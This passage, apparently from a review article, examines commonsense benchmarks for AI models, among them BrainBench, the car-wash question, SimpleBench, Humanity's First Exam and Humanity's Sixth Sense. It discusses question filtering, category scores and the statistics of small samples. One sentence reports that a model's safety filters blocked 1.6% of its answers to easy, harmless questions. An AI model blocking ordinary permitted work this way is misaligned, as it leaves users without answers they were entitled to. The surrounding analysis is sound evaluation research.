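Test designers could have many people answer each question and drop the questions they disagree on. Palta and colleagues suggest that plausibility ratings could help identify the more reliable questions, and Gevers and Daelemans used a version of Social IQA from which other researchers had removed problematic questions. If people agree equally often on the remaining questions of each type, disputed answers can't explain a gap between a model's scores on different types.

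If a test designer keeps only questions on which five people all give the same answer, a question that 80% of the public would answer that way has a 33% chance of being kept. With 23 people, that chance falls below 1%, but a good question with 95% agreement has only a 31% chance of being kept. A looser rule, such as 90% agreement among a large panel, would keep more of the good questions.

The greater problem is that the filter will often remove questions about how late a guest may arrive, who should pay for dinner or whether to take off your shoes at the door, because the answers depend on where people live and how they grew up. An assistant has to get these customs right when it helps someone plan a visit to another family or country. Questions about whether people resent insults will remain, so a high score on the filtered test would show that a model can answer questions about customs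 nearly everyone shares, but not how well it handles the rest. The filter would remove fewer physical questions, although some of them also depend on place, such as whether a house has a cellar or whether it is cold in December.

CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* reports that consensus scores varied little between demographic groups, such as people of different races or political leanings. They varied more with social perceptiveness, the ability to read other people's emotions. But nearly all the raters lived in the United States, so we can't tell from this result how much common sense varies between countries. Groups with similar scores can also hold different beliefs. For example, if two groups each disagree with the majority on 10 claims out of 100, but on different ones, they have the same consensus score and disagree with each other on 20 claims.

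The choice of panel therefore affects which social questions the filter keeps. If everyone on the panel comes from one country, they may agree unanimously on a local custom, and the filter will keep it as if it were universal. With a panel drawn from many countries, the filter will remove that custom, along with much of everyday social life. Nguyen and colleagues' method makes it possible to keep the question and score the model against a named population. A question about whether to take off shoes at the door could then have one answer for homes in Osaka and another for homes in Dallas, and a model would have to give both correctly.

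## BrainBench and SimpleBench: sorting questions by the trap they set

Labels such as "physical" and "social" describe a question's subject but not why a model gets it wrong. Tang therefore sorted the 100 questions in BrainBench, a test from March 2026, by the mistake each could lead a model to make. Each of the 20 categories covers a shortcut that usually works but fails on these questions, such as walking to a place because it is close.

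The test builds on a question that spread online early in 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

### The car-wash test

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, put the same question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose driving on a single try. Over ten further tries, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. Models that chose walking nearly always argued that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel.

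A correct choice sometimes came with a bad argument. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on its first try because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It repeated the argument in all ten later tries but chose walking each time.

Opper also had a polling firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Many of the others probably took the same shortcut as the models. They would presumably have accepted a correction at once, so people too can give an answer that conflicts with what they know. Some respondents were surely just careless, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole result, because 57% of all respondents would have had to pick at random, with everyone else choosing driving.

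Most models still chose walking in two later polls by Opper, both titled *I Want to Wash My Car*. Walking got 22 votes to 12 in one, which covered 35 models, and 36 of 49 votes in the other. The polls covered different sets of models, so they don't show whether models are improving. A correct answer is also weaker evidence than it was, because the question is now well known and newer models may have seen it in training.

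### Twenty shortcuts

BrainBench's rental-car question has the same structure, with a rental agency across the street instead of the car wash. Tang calls this category "implicit physical constraint" because the reader has to infer that the car must be there.

In another question, the user's internet connection is down, and the user must choose between googling the troubleshooting steps and calling the provider. People often look up such steps online, but the official answer is to call, since googling requires the connection that has failed. This question belongs to a category about using a broken device for a task it can't perform.

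Tang counts both the short-distance and broken-device categories as physical reasoning, so a single physical score would combine them. Separate scores could show that a model is misled by questions about short distances but not by those about broken devices, which would give a developer a better idea of what to fix. But sorting by trap relies on a guess about why models fail, and the same wrong answer can have several causes.

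The traps can also conflict. One question is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. Tang's answer is to sail, since the boat has to be at the dock. But a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail, in which case sailing would be the mistake tested in the broken-device category.

Tang also arranges the 20 categories into physical, linguistic, logical and social groups. Oddly, the social group includes "naive physics error", while the linguistic group includes "pragmatic/social intent", which covers requests and sarcasm that a model takes literally. Averaging the category scores gives 55% for the physical group and 68% for the social one. Moving "naive physics error" to the physical group and "pragmatic/social intent" to the social group changes these averages to 58% and 64%, which removes more than half of the 13-point gap even though the models' answers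 are the same.

### Which traps caught the models

Tang tested eight models from Anthropic's Claude family and OpenAI's GPT family, sending each question without further instructions. A language model marked the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3%, using extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason at length before it answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 39.7% each. Both companies have since released stronger models.

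| Category | What the model gets wrong | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Forgets that an object has to be present | 40.0% | 0% | 73% |
| Wrong vantage point | Picks a place from which the target is not visible | 40.0% | 0% | 67% |
| Semantic scope trick | Reads a key word too broadly or too narrowly | 50.0% | 40% | 60% |
| Pragmatic/social intent | Takes a request or sarcasm literally | 56.7% | 33% | 80% |
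| Self-defeating action | Picks an action that undermines the goal | 72.5% | 47% | 80% |
| Temporal impossibility | Recommends something that is already too late | 78.3% | 13% | 100% |
| Scale/growth intuition failure | Underestimates exponential growth | 95.0% | 80% | 100% |

A low score on one physical trap is poor evidence that models are generally weak at physical common sense. Models averaged 40.0% on physical constraints, but 72.5% on "self-defeating action" and 73.3% on "naive physics error", which also concern the physical world. Those two averages are well above the 56.7% for social intent and close to the 78.3% for temporal impossibility.

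The choice of models also affects the averages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 0% on implicit physical constraints, while the other six models averaged 53%. A model that guessed between walking and driving would be right about half the time, so their scores suggest that they consistently followed the shortcut.

Extended thinking raised the overall score by about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but its effects varied widely by category. On social intent, GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points and Claude gained 33.3. On naive physics, GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points and Claude's score did not change. On semantic scope, GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points and Claude lost 20. Tang suggests that a model's first answer is sometimes right and that further reasoning can lead it to a wrong one.

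### Fifteen answers from five questions

Those changes rest on very few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question, which would give 1,000 responses per model, but the tables show only 300. That implies three runs per question, or 15 responses per category. Each response is worth 6.7 points, so a change of 26.7 points amounts to four responses. With ten runs, each response would be worth two points, and a change of 26.7 points would be impossible.

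Even 15 overstates the evidence, because a model tends to give the same answer each time it sees a question. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got 74 questions right on all three runs, which gave 222 of its 241 correct responses. The remaining 19 came from the other 26 questions, so on at least 81 of the 100 questions the three runs were all right or all wrong.

A category score is therefore closer to five observations than to 15. Suppose a model solves four of the five questions. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a range for its score on a very large set of similar questions:

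(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of questions solved, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For four correct answers out of five (*p* = 0.8, *n* = 5), the interval runs from 38% to 96%. For two out of five, it runs from 12% to 77%. A model could therefore score 40% on one five-question category and 80% on another even if it is equally good at both.

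All eight models answered the same five questions, so adding models or runs doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.4's four lost responses on naive physics could come from just two questions. Running those two 100 times would show whether thinking changes the answers to them, but only new questions could show whether it harms reasoning about physics more generally.

Tang acknowledges that five questions are too few for detailed statistics within a category, but considers the full set of 100 enough for analysis by category. The error bars in the chart of total scores could mislead, because they show the gap between a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right on every run, not sampling error. With 100 questions, the top score of 80.3% has a margin of error of about eight points.

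### How many questions a type needs

A developer might want to know whether a model that scores 80% on social questions and 85% on physical ones is really worse at social questions. The number of questions needed per type is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's true scores on the two types. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For true scores of 80% and 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 questions per type. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the chance of detection to 90% and the number of questions to about 1,200 per type.

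| True scores | Questions per type for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 1,200 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 260 |
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 105 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A test with BrainBench's 20 categories would need about 20,000 questions to detect five-point gaps reliably. EWoK averages about 400 items per domain, enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a five-point one.

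These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Near-copies of a question add little, as do repeated runs. Comparing two models on the same questions usually takes fewer questions, because both models get the same easy and hard ones. Comparing two types of question doesn't have this advantage, because the types can't share questions.

### Questions that no model solved

Tang designed the questions to be "trivially easy for humans" but did not test them on people, and lists this as a limitation. The car-wash poll gives some reason for caution about how easy they are, since more than a quarter of people chose walking. The internet question is also somewhat ambiguous, because someone with mobile data could sensibly google the steps on a phone, and a model that assumed this would lose the point.

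All eight models failed three of the 100 questions on every run and solved ten others on every run. The "self-defeating action" category includes questions of both kinds. Its average is 72.5%, but without the one question that every model failed, it would be about 91%, moving the category from ninth easiest to second easiest. The failed question might reveal a weakness that all eight models share, or its official answer might be wrong or debatable. Giving the question to 50 people would help determine which explanation is right.

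### One habit or several?

Tang argues that failures across subjects all come from a model's tendency to give the answer that is right in most similar situations, even when it has learned a fact that rules that answer out. If so, low scores on physical, social and temporal traps could all reflect the same weakness, and training a model on more facts about any one subject would do little good.

Some of BrainBench's results don't fit this explanation well. If models differed only in the strength of one habit, the model most prone to it should do worst on every trap. But GPT-4o, which tied for last place overall, had the highest score of the eight models on semantic scope. GPT-4o mini scored highest on nested negations (73%), and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored lowest (47%). Each category has only five questions, however, so these reversals could be due to chance.

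The claim is also hard to disprove while "the usual answer" is vague. Expecting steady growth is a common shortcut, but models scored 95% on exponential growth questions. Tang suggests that they had seen classic doubling puzzles in training. If so, the correct answer had become the usual one, and the claim fits success as well as failure.

A better test would first measure a model's preference for each shortcut. Researchers could ask the model whether to walk or drive 50 metres, without mentioning a car wash, and record how strongly it favours walking. They could do the same for shortcuts in social and temporal questions. If one habit causes the failures in every subject, the strength of these preferences should predict failures about equally well in each. The test would also need questions where the usual answer is right, such as whether to walk or drive across the street to sign a rental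 form. Otherwise, a model that always rejected the usual answer would appear to have overcome the habit.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives better evidence for Tang's view that models often have the knowledge they fail to use. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question. With a short prompt that guided its reasoning, the model chose driving in all 100 trials. When the same guidance was inside a longer prompt, the model chose driving in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. Seven replies to the second version mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving.

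*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work as described. The requests include numbers that can lead a model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not supply a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%.

| Type of trap | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
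|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Carrying water in a slotted spoon | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| Unsuitable setting | Using a lighter 50 metres under water | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Time or biology | Buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| Rules | Paying with a photograph of banknotes | 63.1% | 46.4% |

Claude did worst on the type where GPT-5.5 did best, which would not be expected if the models differed only in the strength of a single habit. Judging from the percentages, the first type has about 195 requests and the third about 301, far more than a BrainBench category. Up to five requests can be versions of one idea, so the first type may contain as few as 39 separate ideas and the third about 60. Even with so few, Claude's 32-point gap between the two types exceeds its margin of error of about 19 points. GPT-5.5's ten-point gap in the other direction could be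 chance.

As in Com2Sense, item selection may explain part of the gaps, since Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed. They note that the scores don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

Two models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed 27.1% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 27.7%. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases, compared with 22.9% for Gemini. Gemini did not mention the problem at all in 49.4% of cases, compared with 28.6% for GLM-5.1.

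Wu and colleagues then looked at cases where a model had identified a problem but complied anyway. When they removed the original task and asked about the underlying fact, the model often answered correctly. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. This is convincing for these cases but not very surprising, since the models had already identified the problem. Cases where a model never mentioned the problem are a harder test of whether it has the knowledge.

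Wu and colleagues also found that models did worse when a request contained more distracting numbers, and that adding short instructions prevented many of the failures. Both results fit the idea that models have the relevant knowledge but sometimes use a shortcut instead. If the same instruction reduced failures by a similar proportion in every question type, that would be better evidence than the total improvement that one habit causes the failures.

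### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench, one of the tests Tang drew on, has three broad types of question: trick questions, social intelligence, and reasoning about space and time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. The score is an average over five runs.

SimpleBench's public leaderboard has ranked models by their total scores, without a separate score for each type. Separate scores would be imprecise. If the questions were evenly divided, each type would have 71 questions, slightly too few for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a score of 60% and a score of 80%.

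The best models have caught up with SimpleBench's human baseline. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% when the team had tested 13 models. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%. On 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro was second with 86.5%, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit.

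The human baseline is 83.7%, from nine people who each answered 25 questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. The margin of error is at least five points, and probably more because people differ in ability. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is too small to show that it would beat a different group of nine people.

The SimpleBench team has struck out its claim that people beat every tested model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's subtitle. But the introduction still describes SimpleBench as a test on which people with a high-school education outperform the best models.

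SimpleBench's standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer" and asks it to think step by step. BrainBench gives no such guidance. A high SimpleBench score therefore reflects how well a model does when given a hint that the obvious answer may be unrealistic. Users are unlikely to give that hint when they ask an everyday question, such as one about returning a rental car.

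## Humanity's First Exam: one skill per question, in text and in images

Tang sorted BrainBench's questions by the mistake each one is likely to cause. Google researchers tried another way to make wrong answers informative by writing questions that each need only one skill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes their test of 544 easy questions, which came out in November 2026. Of these questions, 316 come with an image, while BrainBench and SimpleBench use only text.

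The team started with 500 trial questions from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary reasoning exams, covering five broad areas such as logical reasoning and visual perception. These areas worked badly because one question often needed several skills. So the team labelled the skills behind each question and clustered the labels into 23 narrow types, including logical deduction, object counting, and "commonsense and physical reasoning".

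Even a narrow question type doesn't fully isolate a skill. One object-counting question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam. A model has to decide which mugs are in front, spot the steam, handle the negation and then count. A wrong total could come from any of these steps.

### How a question got into the exam

Each new question, called a seed, had to target one skill, be easy to explain and be solvable without expertise. A leading model's failure on it had to look absurd, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The team ended up with 321 seeds.

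They then tried to write four variants of each seed by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. At least one of seven models had to get each variant wrong, and the team managed this for 315 seeds. Four people attempted each seed with pen and paper. If at least three of them solved it, the team kept the seed and its variants as a family, which left 251 families. A final audit removed 115 of these for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults. The team then cut one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four questions in each.

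The audit threw out 46% of the families that people could solve. Selecting questions that models fail also selects for bad questions, since a sensible answer to an ambiguous question may be marked wrong.

As with Com2Sense, selecting questions that models get wrong can hide or create gaps between types, though the filter here is looser. A seed could qualify because the weakest of the five models made one mistake in 20 attempts, or because all five failed every time.

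### Very few questions about common sense

The checks removed every family in three of the 23 types, leaving 20 types. One of the three was temporal arithmetic, so the exam has no separate score for time. The table shows the types that are closest to Com2Sense's five.

| Type in the exam | Closest Com2Sense type | Families | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense and physical reasoning | Physical | 4 | 16 |
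| Spatial reasoning | Physical | 17 | 68 |
| Causal and counterfactual reasoning | Causal | 2 | 8 |
| Pragmatic reasoning (implied meaning, sarcasm) | Social, in part | 3 | 12 |
| Mathematical and quantitative reasoning (including comparisons of size) | Comparison, in part | 5 | 20 |
| Temporal arithmetic | Temporal | 0 | 0 |

BrainBench's five-question categories were too small to support conclusions about a type of commonsense, and two families of near-identical causal questions are hardly better. A model that failed one family would lose half of its causal score.

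Kelly and colleagues report the models' scores for four large groups instead. Causal, commonsense and pragmatic questions all fall into "reasoning and language", which has 18 families. Three models share the top score in that group, 88.9%, with a margin of error from 72% to 100%. The team split up the broad areas because they mixed skills, but the published scores mix those skills again, so they can't show whether a model is weak at causal reasoning.

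### Scoring repeated answers

Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the scores for that question are:

- pass@1 = *c*/6, the chance that one answer is right
- pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4)/C(6, 4), the chance that at least one of four answers is right
- pass^4 = C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), the chance that all four are right

Here C(*a*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers out of *a*. C(6, 4) is 15, C(5, 4) is 5, and the value is zero when *a* is less than four.

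| Right answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The family scores extend this to 16 answers, four for each question in the family. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right, calculated by multiplying the four questions' pass^4 values.

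Suppose a model answers each of the four questions six times and gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 answers right. Its pass@1 is 23/24, or 96%, and its family pass@4 is 100%. Its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%, so the one wrong answer lowers this score by two thirds.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
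| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a similar gap for AI agents, which often fail to repeat a success. It also finds that their reliability improved much less than their accuracy over 24 months.

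People answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, which is below the leading models' accuracy. They tried each seed only once and never saw the variants, so there is no human family score. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give a family pass^4 of about 21%. People would probably do better than that, because someone who has understood a question tends to get it right again, but a perfect family score is still a very high standard for anyone.

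Family pass^4 also magnifies gaps between types. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% on mathematical and algorithmic families and 62.4% on vision families, a gap of 21 points. Taking the fourth root of each score gives a rough pass^4 for single questions of about 96% and 89%, a gap of seven points. Gaps in family scores are therefore not comparable with gaps in ordinary accuracy.

Some failures are unrelated to skill. Claude Opus 5.5's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

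### Do failures follow the skill?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, mainly because family pass@4 is close to 100% for nearly all of them. This is weak evidence, because a model that always solves one question in a family and never solves the other three still scores 100%.

Pass@4 on single questions is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost the same, 97.9% and 97.5%, so nearly all of its losses come from about 11 questions that it almost never solves. Less reliable models lose more because their answers vary from run to run. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions a model got wrong all six times.

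The families also allow a more direct test of whether failures reflect a missing skill. If a model lacked a skill, it should fail all four questions in that family. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single questions is 93.8%. If its failures always came in complete families, its family score would also be 93.8%. If failures on the four questions were independent, it would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual score is 80.5%, much closer to the score expected from independent failures. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question.

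Different models tend to fail the same question, though. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants had only 11 wrong answers combined. A missing spatial skill doesn't explain this pattern well. Either something specific to that variant made it hard, or the audit missed an error in its official answer.

So a low score on one of these types may reflect a few awkward pictures or phrasings more than a missing skill. Writing 20 more variants of the awkward question, changing one feature at a time, would help show what makes it hard.

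### Three quarters of the errors are errors of seeing

Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify a sample of the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

Perception errors can only occur on questions with an image, so at least 73% of all errors were on those questions. Since 58% of the questions have an image, 58% of errors would be on them if errors were spread evenly. The models therefore made errors at least 1.9 times as often on image questions as on text ones, a large difference but smaller than one might infer from the 73% alone.

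The labels are approximate because the judge was one of the tested models and people only spot-checked its work. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the perception share at 72%. However, both judges had to interpret the same pictures, so they could make the same mistakes.

On all 315 original seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%). The models had the opposite order on the final seeds, from 98% on mathematical questions down to 83% on vision. If the pictures were simply unclear, people should have struggled with them too, so the results are rather good evidence that the models have a specific weakness in seeing. However, seeing is not one of Com2Sense's five types.

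More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 1.9 points for object counting and 13.8 for commonsense and physical reasoning. Reasoning can't make up for an object the model didn't notice. But the pattern isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained almost 20 points on vision.

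### Is physical common sense one ability?

The exam's commonsense and physical type includes both text and image questions. Combining them into one score makes sense only if a model that knows how objects behave can use that knowledge for both kinds of question.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had fairly similar family scores on reasoning and language, 88.9% and 81.5%, but on vision they scored 90.2% and 30.5%. Someone who saw only the results of a text test would have little reason to expect that gap, and couldn't tell which model would recognize from a photograph that a stack of plates was about to fall.

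Video adds events that unfold over time. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used computer-generated scenes to test four principles:

- permanence: an object still exists when something hides it
- immutability: an object doesn't turn into a different one
- continuity: an object doesn't jump from one place to another
- solidity: an object doesn't pass through another

A model has to tell clips that follow these principles from clips that break them. The method comes from studies that measure how long infants look at a scene. It is also the most direct test of whether a model can spot a violation of physical commonsense, because the violation is shown on screen rather than described.

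Most models scored about 50%, which is chance, while people were nearly perfect. The results date from June 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also have an ambiguity that results on the exam's counting questions don't. If half the clips are impossible, a model that calls every clip possible scores 50%, whether it missed the strange events or detected them but didn't judge them impossible. Bordes and colleagues found that the models had basic visual understanding, but recognising a ball and a screen is easier than noticing that the ball never came out from behind the screen.

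### What the picture implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which Scale AI and the company Elorian released in October 2026, focuses on what people infer from a picture. Its designers rejected any task whose answer would become obvious from a sharp close-up. They also required all reviewers to agree on the answer, and kept 522 of 3,466 drafts. Models answer in their own words, so they can't find the answer by eliminating wrong options.

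People scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%, though each score has a margin of error of about four points.

| | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
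| Social | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Abstract and contextual | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

Social questions were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models. Disputed answers probably don't explain this. People found the abstract questions as hard as the social ones, but the three models in the table scored 8 to 21 points lower on the social ones.

On EWoK, which uses only text, models did best in the social domains, where word associations that photographs lack may have helped them. The two tests differ in many ways besides medium, and the models tested on EWoK were much older. Still, the reversal is a reason not to treat social common sense as a single quantity.

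### Did the model miss it, or see nothing odd?

A wrong answer about a picture can mean that the model didn't perceive the relevant detail, or that it perceived the detail and drew the wrong conclusion. Only the second is a failure of common sense. The two problems also need different fixes. For example, a model that can't see a gap between two books needs better vision rather than more knowledge of how objects fit together.

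Two questions from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) illustrate the difference. One shows horses pulling ploughs and asks whether certain chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, so they are bearing weight. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains were slack. A slack chain bears no load, so the reasoning was sound, but the models misperceived the image.

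The other question asks whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew preparing it. The aircraft's access panels are open, which shows that they are crew, but all three models answered "visitors" every time. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the models failed to detect the open panels or detected them but failed to infer what they meant.

The same uncertainty affects the overall count of causes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture doesn't show, and 5% to reasoning. It counts "missed cue", the largest single cause at 21%, as a failure of inference, but a model that misses a visible cue may not have seen it. Counting these cases as perception failures would raise perception's share to 74%.

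This matters most for social questions. Missed cues made up 39% of failures on questions about what people think or intend, while misreading the intention itself made up 23%. On questions about roles and norms, 40% of failures came from misidentifying an object, a person or a role. The low social score may therefore come more from overlooking a face, a gesture or a uniform than from gaps in the model's knowledge of people.

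### Experiments that separate seeing from judging

GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the pictures, so its correct answers depended on them rather than on guesses from the wording. The drop doesn't explain why it got the other questions wrong when it had the pictures.

When the designers raised the number of video frames from 10 to 500, GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on video tasks. The extra frames don't add to the model's knowledge of the world, so at least 17.9 points' worth of its failures at 10 frames came from missing or poorly sampled evidence.

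The designers also let models use software tools to inspect the pictures on 388 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. Across the four combinations of model and software, failures from missed cues fell from 154 to 110. Depth errors, where a model assumes that two things that overlap in the picture are touching or lined up in space, hardly changed (102 to 101). Zooming in on a flat image reveals a small open panel but not how far away it is.

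These gains support the view that models often failed because they misread the image. But the two Claude models also produced more than ten times as much reasoning when they had the tools, which may explain part of the gains. Extra reasoning without tools had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about what happened before the scene in a picture fell from 64% to 50% when its reasoning effort went up a level. Inspecting an image more doesn't always help either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, models often failed after examining an image at length, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol for about the same score.

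Another experiment would replace each clip with a written account. If a model recognised 50 of 100 impossible events on video and 90 in writing, with few false alarms in either case, about 40 of its 50 video failures would seem to come from difficulty with the video, and the other ten from not knowing or not applying the principle. The account has to be neutral. "The ball vanished behind the screen" more or less reveals the violation, so the writer should record everything in the clip without knowing the question.

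Researchers could also ask separately what happened in a clip and whether it was normal. In an impossible clip, for example, a red ball rolls behind a screen and a blue one rolls out. A model that answers "blue" when asked which ball came out, but classifies the clip as normal, has identified the event correctly but missed that it was impossible. If the model answers "red", it got the event itself wrong.

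Common sense might itself have caused the misreport, since balls normally keep their colour and the model may have filled in the expected one. A control clip in which a blue ball rolls in and a blue ball rolls out would help to settle this. If the model reports the colour correctly there but answers "red" for the impossible clip, it can recognise blue, and the expectation that balls keep their colour has probably overridden the visual evidence.

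## Do scores on one type predict tasks of the same type?

If tests labelled "social" measure a distinct ability, a model's score on one should predict its performance on social tasks better than its performance on physical tasks. The score should also predict performance on social tasks better than a physical test score does.

Gevers and Daelemans checked whether models that did well on a test also did well on eight other tasks. They ran 23 open models from six families on those tasks and on four commonsense tests, a revised version of each, and three control tests on grammar, mathematics and science.

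### Four tests and their revisions

One of the four tests was WinoGrande. The other three date from the same year, 2019, and each has a narrower subject.

Social IQA describes an everyday event and asks about the people in it (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019, *SocialIQA*). In one example, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the model has to choose what Alex will want to do next: taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. Crowd workers wrote some of the wrong options by answering a different question about the same event, such as what Alex did beforehand. A model can therefore get a social question wrong by confusing before with after. BERT-large, the best model at the time, made this mistake when it answered that a guest checking in to a hotel would next want to arrive at a hotel. BERT-large scored 64.5%, and people scored 84.4%.

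Each Physical IQA question gives a goal and two possible ways to reach it. For example, the goal might be to find something lost on a carpet, and the choice is between covering the end of a vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or with a hair net. The hair net is correct because it lets air through and catches the object. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) showed their writers a website of craft projects because, without prompts, people mostly thought of ordinary tools such as forks and hammers. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. RoBERTa scored 77.1%, compared with 94.9% for people.

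Each question in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives the start of a scene and four possible endings. In one example, a woman chases a dog around outside to give it a bath, and the plausible ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled other models but not people. BERT-large chose the right ending 47.3% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people.

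Researchers have since revised all four tests. WinoWhat and the revised Physical IQA reword the original questions. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,954 Social IQA questions by hand and rejected 576 for faults such as ambiguous wording or several equally good answers.

HellaSwag lost the most questions when cleaned. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found that models still chose the same ending 68% of the time on average when the start of the scene was removed. Many of these choices must therefore depend on the endings alone. They removed questions that most models could answer without the scene, along with ungrammatical and ambiguous ones. Their cleaned version, GoldenSwag, has 1,525 of the original 10,042 questions.

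### Eight tasks to predict

| Group | Task | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | CEI | 31 | Work out what a speaker feels |
| | SARC7 | about 100 | Classify a sarcastic remark |
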